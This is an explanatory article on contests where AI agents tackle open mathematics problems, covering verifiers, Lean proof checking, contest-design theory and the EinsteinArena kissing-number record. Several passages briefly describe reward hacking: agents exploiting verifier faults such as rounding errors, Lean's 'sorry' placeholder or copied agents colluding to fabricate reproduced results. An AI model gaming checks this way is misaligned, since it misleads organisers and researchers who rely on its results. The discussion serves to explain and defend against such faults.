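# How teams of AI agents compete on open problems, and how their approaches can be compared

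## What a contest between AI agents on open problems consists of

In a contest between AI agents on open problems, people or laboratories run their AI systems on the same unsolved questions, and an organiser ranks the results. Most of the questions so far come from mathematics, where answers are easiest to check, and some come from engineering and the sciences. These contests spread in 2026, after systems built on language models had begun to improve on records that human researchers had held for years. The contests produce new results for mathematicians and give people who study AI a test whose answers no model can have memorised, as well as a chance to watch how agents behave when they pursue a score with little supervision.

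An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter or a web connection. The model itself only turns text into text, so software around it, called the harness, prompts it, runs the code it writes, feeds the output back and controls when it stops. A harness can be as simple as one prompt per problem, or it can put a draft through many rounds of criticism. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second round of a project that sets research-level mathematics problems for AI systems. It found that university teams could get better mathematics out of public models by building harnesses around them, at a substantial extra cost. A ranking therefore almost always compares models together with their harnesses and whatever their owners spent.

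An agent team is several agents that enter or run as one competitor. For example, one agent might draft proofs while another looks for gaps in them. A swarm is a large number of agents working at the same time, with or without a coordinator. A single laboratory can launch a swarm, or one can form unplanned in a public contest when many owners point their agents at the same problem.

### Scoring an answer that nobody knew

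An open problem has no known answer, or its best known result can still be improved. There is no answer key, but a contest is still possible because checking a solution is often far easier than finding one.

In February 2026, for example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, added the Hadamard matrix of order 668 to its list of open problems. The task is to fill a 668-by-668 grid with +1 and −1 so that any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. The number of possible grids has more than 134,000 digits, far too many to try one by one. An ordinary computer can check a proposed grid in seconds by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes about 150 million single comparisons. In August 2026 Epoch provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic reported a solution and credited three humans and Claude, the company's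 model.

Many open problems ask for the best of something, such as the densest packing or the smallest constant. To judge entries to these problems, the organiser needs only the current record for comparison. An entry that beats the record is new knowledge, but it is usually not the best possible answer, and its score doesn't show how far it is from that answer.

*OpenProblemBench* (2026), a benchmark in the theoretical sciences, also uses problems that are very hard to solve but comparatively straightforward to check. Choosing such problems excludes a good deal of research, such as finding the right question or the right definition. Abouzaid and colleagues left that work out because they had no concrete proposal for an experiment that would measure it. Contests therefore test agents only on the part of research that somebody can check.

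Some organisers replace open problems with solved ones whose answers the contestants cannot look up. The questions in *First Proof* (2026), the project's first round, came from mathematicians' own work, and the mathematicians had solved them but not yet put them on the internet. The organisers posted the answers in encrypted form beforehand. They know that such a question has a solution and roughly how hard it is, which they cannot know about the Hadamard matrix, but a correct entry does not solve an open problem.

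### Three kinds of check

The cheapest check is a program that computes a score. The kissing number problem asks how many equal balls can touch a central ball without overlapping. On a flat table the answer is six, as anyone can confirm with coins. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, present an open mathematics platform, EinsteinArena, where a program scores attempts at the eleven-dimensional version. It gives every ball radius 1, places each centre *x* at distance 2 from the middle, and adds up how far each pair falls short of the distance it needs:

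C = Σ max(0, 2 − |xᵢ − xⱼ|), over all pairs i < j.

Six evenly spaced coins score 0, so the arrangement is valid. Seven evenly spaced coins sit about 1.74 apart, so each of the seven neighbouring pairs falls short by about 0.26, and the score is about 1.85. An agent can use this score to see whether it is getting closer, which it couldn't do with only a pass or fail. But an arrangement that scores 0.000001 is still not valid, and a checking program tests only what its author thought to test. Epoch dropped two problems from its list in July 2026 because their checking programs, which it calls verifiers, would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough.

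A proof needs a different check, which a proof assistant provides by testing every logical step. In Lean, the proof assistant most relevant here, a mathematical statement is a *type*, in the programmer's sense of a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a Lean proof of "if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold" takes a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q, and returns the pair in reverse order. If the author forgets to swap them, Lean rejects the proof because a proof of p is where a proof of q should be.

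Serious proofs contain an enormous number of such steps, and authors leave most of them to *tactics*, small programs that fill them in. Each tactic produces a proof object, which a small core program called the kernel checks. A bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten overall soundness, as Lean's reference manual explains. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery that can build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. This method can check proofs that no referee would read. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its agents had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem about 13 million lines long. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project at Imperial College London to formalise the theorem, could compile the code and confirm the result.

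This guarantee has limits. The kernel checks that a proof fits the formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement means what the mathematicians meant. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for missing steps. According to Lean's documentation, it can prove anything and does not belong in a finished proof. An auditor can catch it because Lean records the axioms behind each proof, as Lean's *Axioms* explains. The kernel can also be wrong. In 2026, a bug let a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous question about whole numbers, pass Lean's check. The disproof failed once the developers fixed the bug.

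How carefully a proof needs checking depends on who wrote it. Lean's advice on validation distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious ones that try to mislead, and recommends additional steps for the latter. It is safer to treat proofs from an agent under pressure to score well as possibly malicious, because the agent may stumble on reward hacking, a way of raising the score that defeats its purpose.

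Most mathematics is still written in prose, which expert referees have to check. In First Proof's second round, at least two specialists read each solution without knowing which system had produced it. Their reports repeatedly describe solutions that work through the routine parts in detail but justify the hardest step only by saying that it follows from "standard arguments". A scoring program cannot evaluate such an argument, and Lean would reject the step without showing whether the idea behind it was good. Referees can judge the idea, as well as the solution's novelty and whether it cites sources properly, but they are scarce. The organisers recruited about 30 mathematicians for 39 solutions.

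Organisers also combine these methods. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) gives the prompts for having a language model grade a written proof and the accompanying code separately, each as correct, partial or seriously flawed. Code that does not compile automatically gets the lowest grade. Grading with a model is inexpensive, but the model can make mistakes. Where the organisers attached earlier AI reviews, they told the grader that these might be wrong.

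### From posting to ranking

A cycle starts when an organiser posts a problem. If a program will score the answers, the post specifies the problem statement, the exact answer format, whether high or low scores win, and the verifier. EinsteinArena also publishes the verifier's source code, so an agent can test any number of candidates on its owner's machine and submit only the promising ones.

Competitors then register. EinsteinArena requires the agent to solve a small computational puzzle, to deter spam, but registration does not require naming the agent's owner. First Proof's second round had much stricter entry rules. Systems had to use publicly available models, and their makers had to let the organisers publish the code and logs.

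The agents then work for a day or for months and submit their entries. A platform with a verifier runs it on each submission in an isolated environment and updates the leaderboard. If referees judge the entries, the organisers remove the names, send the entries out and wait for reports. They also have to decide how to score a wrong answer. In First Proof's third round, whose results came out on 14 October 2026, an incorrect solution could score below zero while a blank one scored zero, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics. That rule penalises entrants for wasting referees' time with bad proofs.

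Deciding who deserves credit for a solution can be harder than deciding whether it is correct. Epoch used to count a problem as solved by AI only if the AI had worked autonomously, and as solved by humans otherwise. In September 2026 it added a third label, "human + AI", after several cases in which people had steered an AI through many rounds to a solution they would probably not have reached without it. One person who worked on a joint solution said that "it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions.

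At the end of the cycle, the organiser either shares the results or seals them until a deadline. If the organiser shares the leading solution at once, the next agent can download it and build on it. The chain of earlier submissions behind a solution is called its lineage. Sealing the entries makes it possible to see what each team's system could do without help from the others.

### Who runs the agents, who sees what, who judges

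These choices tend to come in three bundles.

| | Open contest | Refereed contest | Fixed-budget test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Anyone's agent | Registered entrants who accept common rules | Systems that the organisers select |
| Who runs the agents | Their owners | The owners or the organisers | The organisers, each agent separately |
| What competitors see of each other | Results, and often whole solutions, while the contest runs | Nothing until the deadline | Nothing |
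| Who judges | Usually a verifier | The organisers or outside experts | A verifier or graders, under one procedure for all |
| Limits on time or spending | Usually none | A deadline | Stated limits, the same for every agent |

The bundles can overlap. In First Proof's second round, the organisers ran all four systems themselves on identical rented machines, with a limit of 24 hours, and then gave the solutions to referees. The round was therefore a refereed contest with most of the features of a fixed-budget test. However, the organisers capped the time but not the number of tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for), so one system could use far more tokens than another within the same 24 hours.

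### Contests in simulated worlds

Researchers held competitions between "agents" long before AI agents competed on open problems, using the word for any program that acts on its own, with or without a language model. In the *Supply Chain Management League*, part of the long-running automated negotiation competition ANAC, each agent runs a simulated factory and tries to make a profit. It must negotiate every purchase and sale with the other agents, and how well it does depends on which other agents are competing.

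MOASEI, a competition held at a conference on multi-agent systems, simulates wildfires, attacks on computer networks and ride-sharing, with agents and tasks that can appear or disappear during a simulation. *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025* (2025) lists among its measures how well a strategy holds up as these changes increase. *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (Patino, Billings and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight teams registered and one submitted a final entry, for ride-sharing. That entry won its track with an average of 13.6 completed trips per episode, fewer than the 15.4 averaged by the best of the simple rules the organisers used for comparison.

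A win of that kind depends on who else entered. A valid Hadamard matrix of order 668 would be just as valuable if nobody else had entered, and it would stay valid after the contest closed. Unlike a mathematics leaderboard, though, simulated worlds can test bargaining and adaptation directly.

### From AlphaEvolve to shared platforms

Google DeepMind (2025) traces the work that led to these contests to 2023, when it used a language model to write short functions that yielded new, provably correct results on an open problem. The successor, AlphaEvolve, came out in May 2025. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe how the system works. The user supplies a starting program and a scoring function. The system then repeatedly draws some earlier programs from a database, puts them into a prompt with their scores, and asks a language model for a change. It runs and scores the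 altered program, then stores it for later rounds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up, likens this loop to natural selection, in which the language model produces mutations and the scoring function measures fitness.

For many of the mathematical problems, the program in the loop was a method of searching for the answer, not the answer itself. It received the best construction so far and a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to find a better one. There is a contest of sorts inside such a system, and inside later ones that rank their own ideas, but all the competitors belong to the same owner.

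DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard method from 1969 needs 49. It also raised the record for the kissing number in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593. The researchers chose the problems themselves from those a program can score, so the 20% applies only to their list, not to open problems in general.

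Each run was also private, so nobody outside could look at a failed attempt or continue an unfinished construction. Bianchi and colleagues built EinsteinArena to change that. First Proof had released its first ten questions for anyone to attempt in February 2026. EinsteinArena opened on 19 March with problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, and many of AlphaEvolve's records became the scores that other people's agents had to beat.

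## What theory and contests between humans predict

People ran contests to solve open problems long before AI agents could enter them. EinsteinArena and First Proof differ in who may take part and how much competitors may see of each other's work, and economists and philosophers have studied both choices. Their models describe human solvers, who get discouraged, work separately and bring different backgrounds. Because agents differ from these solvers, some of the models' predictions apply more strongly to agents and others don't apply.

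### Many attempts at one problem

The case for setting many agents on one problem starts with simple arithmetic. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and k attempts are independent of each other, at least one of them succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Twenty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, produce at least one success about 64% of the time. If the twenty attempts instead fall into five groups of four identical attempts, each group succeeds or fails together. There are then effectively only five attempts, and the chance of at least one success drops to about 23%. Both cases use the same computing time and average one success per twenty attempts, but identical attempts succeed four at a time, when one success would be enough.

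Two runs of the same language model are rarely identical, because the model picks its words partly at random, but they share the same training and so the same gaps. As a simplified example, suppose that the model can never solve half the problems on a list and has a 10% chance per attempt on the rest, so that its average success rate is 5%. For a problem picked at random from the list, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is about 44%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%. The average alone doesn't distinguish this list from one on which every problem has a 5% chance per attempt. To tell them apart, somebody has to run many attempts at each problem and see whether the failures are concentrated on the same ones.

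### How many competitors to admit

Economists were less keen on open entry than the arithmetic alone would justify, because human competitors react to each other. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) models a research tournament in which contestants look for the innovation worth most to a sponsor, and the winner gets a prize fixed in advance. Each contestant puts in less effort as the field grows, so Taylor concluded that the sponsor should limit entry. In some later models, the sponsor does best with as few as two contestants, which is enough for rivalry and gives each an even chance.

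Sponsors often did the opposite. InnoCentive, a company that posts research problems for industrial clients, offered them to a pool of 95,000 scientists, typically for $10,000 to $50,000 a solution. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, showed that this can make sense. Unlike a sales manager, who wants every salesperson to do well, a research sponsor would rather have one outstanding idea and a hundred bad ones than 101 good ones. A bigger field lowers everyone's effort but brings in more varied ideas, and the sponsor needs only the best one.

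How this balance comes out depends on the project. In what Terwiesch and Xu call a trial-and-error project, the goal is clear but nobody can tell how good a solution is without testing it. Their example is a pill that reduces grey hair, and the search for a better kissing arrangement is similar. Each solver buys as many trials as she likes, and the best trial of all wins the prize. With the kind of randomness that Terwiesch and Xu assume, a solver's chance of winning equals her share of all the trials. If n equal solvers compete for a prize A, and one trial costs c, each does best by running

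m = A(n − 1) / (n²c)

trials. Let the prize be $10,000 and a trial cost $100. Two solvers then run 25 trials each, 50 in all. Five run 16 each, 80 in all, and ten run 9 each, 90 in all. Every newcomer discourages the others, but the total still grows. A sponsor who cares only about the best solution should therefore let everyone in and charge no entry fee.

By the same formula, the total never reaches 100 trials, so even an unlimited number of solvers would give the sponsor less than twice as many trials as two would. A cost of entry also limits how many solvers take part. Before paying it, each solver expects a profit of A/n². If entry costs $100 on top of the cost of trials, ten solvers break even on average, and an eleventh would leave them all with an expected loss.

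Some projects, such as converting a drawing into another format, depend only on skill and effort. Effort falls fastest in these projects as more solvers enter, and open entry helps the sponsor only if solvers' skills differ enough for a larger crowd to include a much better solver. A sponsor who cares about the average entry should restrict entry in every type of project. This partly applies to organisers who rely on referees, because the referees have to read the bad entries too.

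Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested the trade-off on data from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. In its regular events, typically several hundred programmers had 75 minutes for three problems, and a test program scored their code. TopCoder divided them into rooms of at most 20, and they competed mainly within their own room. Some registered but didn't turn up, so one room might have 20 competitors and the next 16, more or less by accident. The data covered 9,661 of these small contests over 645 problems, with a skill rating for every programmer.

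Each additional rival lowered the average score in a room by 4.6 points, against a typical average of 283. The top score fell by only 0.9 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. Each extra rival lowered the top score by about 5.5 points on problems from a single familiar category with a standard solution, but raised it by about 2.2 points on problems that combined several categories and had no standard solution.

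Open problems are among the most uncertain problems, so on this evidence contest organisers should admit many competitors to work on them. But nearly all the rooms held between 15 and 20 people, so the evidence shows little about the difference between two competitors and two thousand. The researchers also had to infer effort from scores, since they couldn't observe it directly. Average scores fell by a similar amount in contests without prize money, so people apparently respond to their chances of a good rank as well as to their chances of winning money.

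Nobody has shown that agents respond in that way. An agent's harness usually sets the number of rounds, and its owner sets the budget. An agent that reads a leaderboard might give up early, but a crowded field is more likely to discourage the owner, who can stay away or spend less. Owners who enter to test or advertise a system may not mind the crowd. If so, the drawback that worried Taylor mostly disappears, and open entry looks better for agents than for people. Taylor's reason for holding a tournament is also weaker. A fixed prize for the best entry helps when no court could verify what a researcher had achieved, but anybody with a computer can verify a Hadamard matrix, so the sponsor could promise to pay for one instead.

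Copying causes more trouble, because an owner can enter fifty copies of one agent for the price of fifty runs, and the number of entrants then no longer shows how much variety a contest has. In Terwiesch and Xu's trial-and-error model this would be harmless, since an owner's chance of winning depends on how many trials she buys, not on how many names she enters them under. But the model assumes that trials are independent draws, and ninety trials by copies of one AI model may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones, for the reasons in the arithmetic above. It also leaves out learning from one trial to the next, which is how AlphaEvolve progresses, so an agent that builds on its own failures may get more out of ninety trials than the formula predicts.

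### Showing solutions during the contest or afterwards

Scientists usually publish their work once it is finished, but the laboratories of the Human Genome Project agreed to release DNA sequences within 24 hours of discovery so that others could build on them. *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) compared early and late disclosure in an experiment on TopCoder.

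The researchers recruited 733 of the site's members to work on a problem from Harvard Medical School, which was to write a program that would annotate 100,000 genetic sequences as accurately and quickly as possible. A test program scored each submission, so competitors could keep improving their work during the two-week contest. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups of equal skill, with 244 or 245 in each. In the first group, members could see scores and rankings but no code until the contest ended. In the second, members could see every submission immediately. The third group worked in private for one week and in the open for the other.

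The prize money was $1,000 a week for each group. In the closed group, it all went to the writers of the five best programs. In the open group, half went to the writers of the five best programs and half to the people whose earlier code those writers said they had drawn on.

| | Code hidden until the end | Hidden in week one, visible in week two | Visible throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
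| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score, out of 100 | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group had fewer participants, who submitted about three programs each, compared with seven in the closed group. They also reported less work, 10 hours compared with 14, but produced the best program by a wide margin. Of the 33 people who submitted something, 30 had looked at other people's code, an average of 34 programs each. The gain was concentrated near the top. Reaching the top tenth took a score of 94 in the open group and 47 in the closed group, while the medians were about the same.

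The top score is the least secure of these results. Boudreau and Lakhani ran each policy once, and in an open group a single lucky program can raise the scores of everyone who copies it, so thirty-three scores that share code are closer to one observation than to thirty-three. The group that switched halfway adds some support, because it came out in between on most measures, but it was also a single group. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against generalising from the higher score. They do generalise the trade-off, in which early disclosure reduces effort and narrows the search but lets people reuse good work. Even the drop in effort has more than one possible cause, because the prize for finishing first was half as large in the open group.

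The evidence that the open group narrowed its search also has limits. Three experts recorded which of ten techniques each program used, and counted each combination as one approach. The closed group tried more approaches, but it also made more than three times as many submissions, so the open group had more variety per submission. Better evidence of convergence is that programmers in the open group tried an average of 1.7 approaches each, against 2.0 in the closed group. Boudreau and Lakhani couldn't fully separate a change of direction from a lack of effort.

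Early disclosure suits problems for which a good approach is already visible and needs refining, but everyone may end up refining an approach that doesn't work. On problems that need a new idea, the organiser might do better to keep the work private for longer and accept that most of the effort will be wasted.

This trade-off favors openness more for agents than it did for the programmers. An agent can read every earlier submission in minutes, so reuse takes less time. Its effort depends on a budget, so it won't work less because others might benefit, although its owner could decide to wait and copy the leader on the last day. Hiding the code may also protect variety less than it did on TopCoder, because copies of one model can arrive at the same approach without seeing each other's work. Agents in open contests have converged on a few ideas, but we can't tell from the experiment how much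 of that comes from what they read and how much from what they have in common.

### Whether a varied team beats the best solvers

If variety matters so much, an organiser or laboratory might choose solvers for their differences rather than their individual results. Hong and Page made the best-known argument for doing so in their 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In its model, a team picked at random from a large pool of capable solvers outperforms a team of the best individuals. Hong and Page used "diversity" to mean differences in how people represent a problem and search for an answer, not necessarily differences of race, gender or age, as the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explained when the paper came out.

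In their simulation, the problem is a ring of positions, each with a random value, and a solver is a short list of step lengths. The solver tries its steps from its current position, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps helps. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck. A teammate with the same steps would be stuck there too, but one with different steps may find a higher value, even if it is a worse solver overall. The best solvers in a large pool tend to have similar steps, so a team of them gets stuck early.

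The claim spread into arguments about management and democracy and drew sharp criticism. The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, called the original paper's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and treated the paper as an example of the misuse of mathematics in the social sciences. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the models and found them inadequate for studying the trade-off between diversity and ability. They concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

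The result relies on the best solvers becoming more and more alike as the pool grows, until the team of experts is in effect one expert repeated. This is a weakness when the argument is applied to human experts, who usually disagree about many things. It is less of a weakness for agents, because a team might be fifty copies of the leading model, which fits the assumption fairly well.

Whether a varied team would do better still depends on which problems its members fail to solve. In the earlier example, the strongest model cannot solve half the problems on the list, so twenty attempts succeed 44% of the time. Ten of those attempts could go instead to a weaker model that averages only 4% per attempt. If the weaker model has an 8% chance on each problem the stronger one cannot solve and none on the rest, the mixed team succeeds about 61% of the time. If its 8% chance is on the problems the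 stronger model can already solve, the mixed team succeeds 42% of the time, slightly less often than the strong model alone. Each model's average score is the same in both cases. Different laboratories train their models on much of the same text, so their models may still fail on the same problems.

### How much researchers should tell each other

In Hong and Page's relay, solvers pass on everything they have found. The philosopher Kevin Zollman asked whether a scientific community can share too much. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he simulated researchers who choose between a familiar method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each researcher uses the method that currently looks better to her, reports her results to certain colleagues, and revises her beliefs based on her own results and those she hears from others.

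Suppose the old method works half the time and the new one 55% of the time. In a trial with ten patients, the new method will cure four or fewer about 26% of the time and look worse than the old one. If everybody hears about a few such trials early on, they may all go back to the old method. Then nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake. When each researcher talks only to two neighbours, misleading results spread slowly, and somebody is likely to keep testing the new method long enough to correct the mistake. In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected communities found the better method more often, but took longer.

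Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) adds that researchers who start out with strong beliefs can share everything and still keep both methods in use for a while. Combining strong beliefs with limited communication backfires, because stubborn people who rarely hear from each other may disagree for too long to settle on a method.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that talking less helps only when the community is small, the trials are small, and the methods are almost equally good. Trial size matters because, with the numbers above, the better method looks worse only about 13% of the time with 100 patients in each trial, and almost never with 1,000. On such easier problems, full communication is about as reliable as limited communication, and quicker. Nobody can be sure beforehand how hard a real problem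 is in this sense, so the models don't support a general rule that researchers should share less.

In mathematics contests, a verifier gives the same arrangement the same score every time, but agents can't be sure whether an approach that scores badly today would win after another week's work. If every agent follows the leaderboard, this uncertainty can end work on an approach early, just as unlucky trials can. Zollman's simulated researchers also start with different, randomly chosen beliefs, and a sparse network only preserves existing disagreement. Copies of one agent may have little disagreement to preserve. Experiments have also found that language models sometimes give up a correct answer when others disagree. The rational researchers in these simulations never do so merely because they are outnumbered.

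One advantage of agents is that they are far easier to control than people. An organiser can use software to set exactly which results each agent sees and to instruct an agent to stay with an unpopular approach for a fixed number of rounds, whereas nobody can enforce either for long in a human laboratory.

### A contest designed for agents

*MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) proposes studying such rules through multi-agent collaborative competition, with agents from many owners. The agents work on a common dataset and post their results to a shared record called a blackboard. Each entry gives the predictive model the agent built, its settings and its score, and states whether the result is new or an attempt to reproduce someone else's. Other agents can then see what their competitors have already tried. Oyama and colleagues worry that without such a record, large numbers of agents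 would repeat the same analyses and waste a great deal of energy.

Agents can earn rewards for intermediate results as well as for winning. When another agent reproduces a result under the same conditions, both it and the original submitter get a reward, which gives agents' owners a reason to document their work properly. TopCoder's open group also paid people whose code proved useful, but that scheme relied on the winners to name them. Oyama and colleagues also suggest writing the reward rule in a form that a computer can adjust, such as a neural network, and improving it with data from the blackboard. The organiser would still have to decide what to aim for, since a rule that reduces duplicated work might also reduce the variety of ideas.

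Oyama and colleagues report no experiments. They list as open questions whether any of this works and whether a more diverse set of agents would search more widely. Judging by the evidence from humans, the blackboard should help agents reuse and refine good approaches, but it could also lead them all to the same one. The reward for reproducing results makes most sense in machine learning, where a score can depend on luck or on a setting that nobody wrote down. In a contest over kissing arrangements, the verifier already reproduces every result with very little computation.

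Copying agents causes problems here too. An owner with two agents could post a result with one, reproduce it with the other and collect both rewards. Oyama and colleagues list collusion between submitters and reproducers as a risk, along with large numbers of fabricated results. Even an honest reproduction is weaker evidence if the second agent is a copy of the first, because both may make the same mistake.

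## An open mathematics contest: EinsteinArena

Oyama and colleagues have only proposed their contest, but EinsteinArena, a simpler one with a shared public record, has been running since March 2026. The company Together AI built it with researchers at Stanford University. Anyone's agent can work on its open mathematics problems, download the leading solutions and discuss them with other agents. About three weeks after it opened, the record for the eleven-dimensional kissing problem rose from 593 balls to 604. Anyone can check the new arrangement, but it is much harder to check the organisers' claim that the agents found it by working together and that none could have found it alone.

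### Entering and competing

An owner enters an agent by giving it the address of a text file with instructions, and the agent does the rest through the platform's programming interface. To register, the agent must solve a puzzle. The server sends a random value, and the agent must find a number n such that applying SHA-256 to the value and n together gives an output that begins with a set number of zero bits. SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any input into a string of bits that looks random, so the agent can only find n by guessing. If the server asked for 20 zeros, this would take about a million guesses on average, or a few seconds on a laptop. Registering one account therefore takes very little computing time, but registering thousands would take a substantial amount.

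Solving the puzzle doesn't prove that an entrant is an AI agent, because a person could write a short script to solve it, though James Zou, one of the organisers, described it as a way to prove this in a conference talk, AI Engineer's *Einstein Arena* (2026). The platform also has no web form for submitting solutions, which makes it awkward for people to use, but they can use a script for that too. The leaderboard therefore shows which account submitted a solution but not how much of the work a person did.

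Bianchi and colleagues based many of the problems and verifiers on the work on AlphaEvolve, and added checks for invalid submissions. A valid submission can go onto the leaderboard, which shows only each agent's best solution to each problem. The platform also keeps an agent's earlier personal bests, so the agent's progress can be reconstructed. It does not store submissions that fail or score lower, so its records can't show how many attempts a new result took or how much computing the agents' owners paid for.

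To take first place, an agent must beat the leader by a minimum amount, which the organisers set separately for each problem. If the leader has 0.9620 and the minimum is 0.0001, a score of 0.96205 is not enough to take the lead. Without this rule, an agent could download the leading solution, adjust it in the last decimal place and claim the top spot, and differences in how computers round numbers could reorder the leaderboard. But if the minimum were too large, agents would have little reason to submit small improvements that others might build on.

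Each problem also has a discussion board where agents can post half-finished constructions, ask whether anyone has tried a method, or warn others about a numerical fault. A moderation step based on Llama Guard, a language model that flags harmful messages, screens each post before it appears. The boards are the only part of the platform that preserves failed ideas, and only when an agent describes them.

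### From 593 balls to 594

The kissing problem uses the penalty from the earlier coin example, max(0, 2 − d) for each pair of balls whose centres are d apart. The verifier first rescales every submitted centre to distance 2 from the middle, so only the directions of the balls matter. If two directions form an angle θ, the centres are 4 sin(θ/2) apart. At 60 degrees the centres are exactly 2 apart and the balls touch, while at 59 degrees they are about 1.970 apart, so the balls overlap and add about 0.030 to the penalty. The task is to find as many directions as possible with no two less than 60 degrees apart. For 594 balls, all 176,121 pairs must meet this condition.

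In eleven dimensions, the record for the number of equal balls touching a central ball of the same size stood at 582 for about 40 years after 1980. The mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592 in 2022, and AlphaEvolve raised it to 593 in 2025. Agents on EinsteinArena were asked to find an arrangement of 594.

For the first weeks, no agent came close. An agent named CHRONOS made small improvements to early submissions. Another, Gradient, found a different arrangement with a penalty of 0.156, and several agents, including CHRONOS, spent a long time refining it without changing its basic shape. On 8 April, alpha_omega_agents submitted an arrangement in which the balls formed a new pattern, with a penalty of 0.0119, about a thirteenth of Gradient's.

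Other agents immediately began to work on the new arrangement. Together AI's announcement, *EinsteinArena* (2026), published the following week, describes how they kept overtaking each other on the leaderboard for hours. They reduced the remaining overlap by many orders of magnitude while keeping the same 17,088 pairs of balls in contact. But the balls still overlapped, so the arrangement wasn't yet valid.

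KawaiiCorgi, the agent that reached zero, changed the quantity it was minimising. If cᵢ and cⱼ are two centres, each at distance 2 from the middle, the square of the distance between them is 8 − 2cᵢ·cⱼ. The product cᵢ·cⱼ comes from multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Two balls therefore touch exactly when cᵢ·cⱼ = 2, and the agent minimised

Σ (cᵢ·cⱼ − 2)².

Bianchi and colleagues write this sum over all pairs, but 594 balls can't all touch each other, so the sum can reach zero only if it covers just the pairs meant to touch.

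This helps because the new expression is smooth, whereas the original penalty has a kink wherever two balls begin to overlap. If the agent moves the centres by small shifts sᵢ and sⱼ, their product changes by

cᵢ·sⱼ + cⱼ·sᵢ + sᵢ·sⱼ.

When the shifts are around 10⁻¹⁰, the last term is around 10⁻²⁰, so the agent can ignore it at first. This leaves one linear equation for each touching pair, in 6,534 unknowns (eleven coordinates for each of 594 balls). LSQR, a standard algorithm from 1982, finds the shifts that come closest to satisfying all the equations. The agent moves the balls and repeats the calculation. The ignored term becomes the error in the next round, so under good conditions an error of 10⁻¹⁰ falls to about 10⁻²⁰ and then to about 10⁻⁴⁰.

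Bianchi and colleagues report that the penalty dropped from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰, while the announcement gives a starting value of 10⁻¹³. In both accounts, the penalty was still above zero. KawaiiCorgi then noticed that most of the products were extremely close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 or 1, which suggested an underlying exact arrangement. It rounded them to those numbers and got a valid arrangement of 594 balls, although rounding could have made some balls overlap.

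### Repairing the verifier during the contest

Agents made the overlaps between balls too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to detect. Computers usually store decimal numbers in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, so a distance that falls short of 2 by 10⁻²⁰ is stored as exactly 2. With this arithmetic, the verifier would have computed a penalty of zero for two overlapping balls and could have accepted an invalid arrangement as a new record.

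The organisers had to rewrite the verifier overnight while agents were still submitting. They moved the calculation to a slower format and eventually set it to 80 digits, enough to detect an overlap of 10⁻⁵⁰. Any fixed number of digits can still miss a small enough overlap, such as 10⁻⁹⁰ in this case, so the verifier uses exact arithmetic, which involves no rounding, for submissions made up of whole numbers.

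The exact test is simple to do by hand. Two directions x and y are at least 60 degrees apart if x·y is zero or negative, or if

4(x·y)² ≤ |x|²|y|²,

where |x|² is the sum of the squares of the coordinates of x. Take x = (2, 0, 0, 0) and y = (1, 1, 1, 1), with zeros in all the other positions. Then x·y = 2, and both sides equal 16, so the balls touch without overlapping. KawaiiCorgi's rounding mattered because it turned a very good approximation into an arrangement that could pass a test like this one.

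Bianchi and colleagues often had to strengthen their verifiers against invalid solutions, numerical instability and numbers too large for the program to handle. Such faults matter even when agents don't intend to deceive, because a search that keeps whatever lowers the score will tend to find any solutions that the verifier scores too favorably. Making the verifier public makes these faults easier to find, both for agents and for people who want to report them.

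### From 594 to 604 under the organisers' direction

The independent entrants raised the record by one ball. Bianchi and colleagues write that the other ten came afterwards, when "we had agents build on their result". But their April announcement credited the agents with the whole increase. Later papers by other mathematicians also describe 604 as the work of agents collaborating on the platform.

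The problem required 594 balls, and an arrangement with a penalty of zero already had the best possible score, so entrants had no obvious reason to continue. The organisers later raised the number to 604, so the record doesn't show whether the open contest would have gone further if they had asked for 595.

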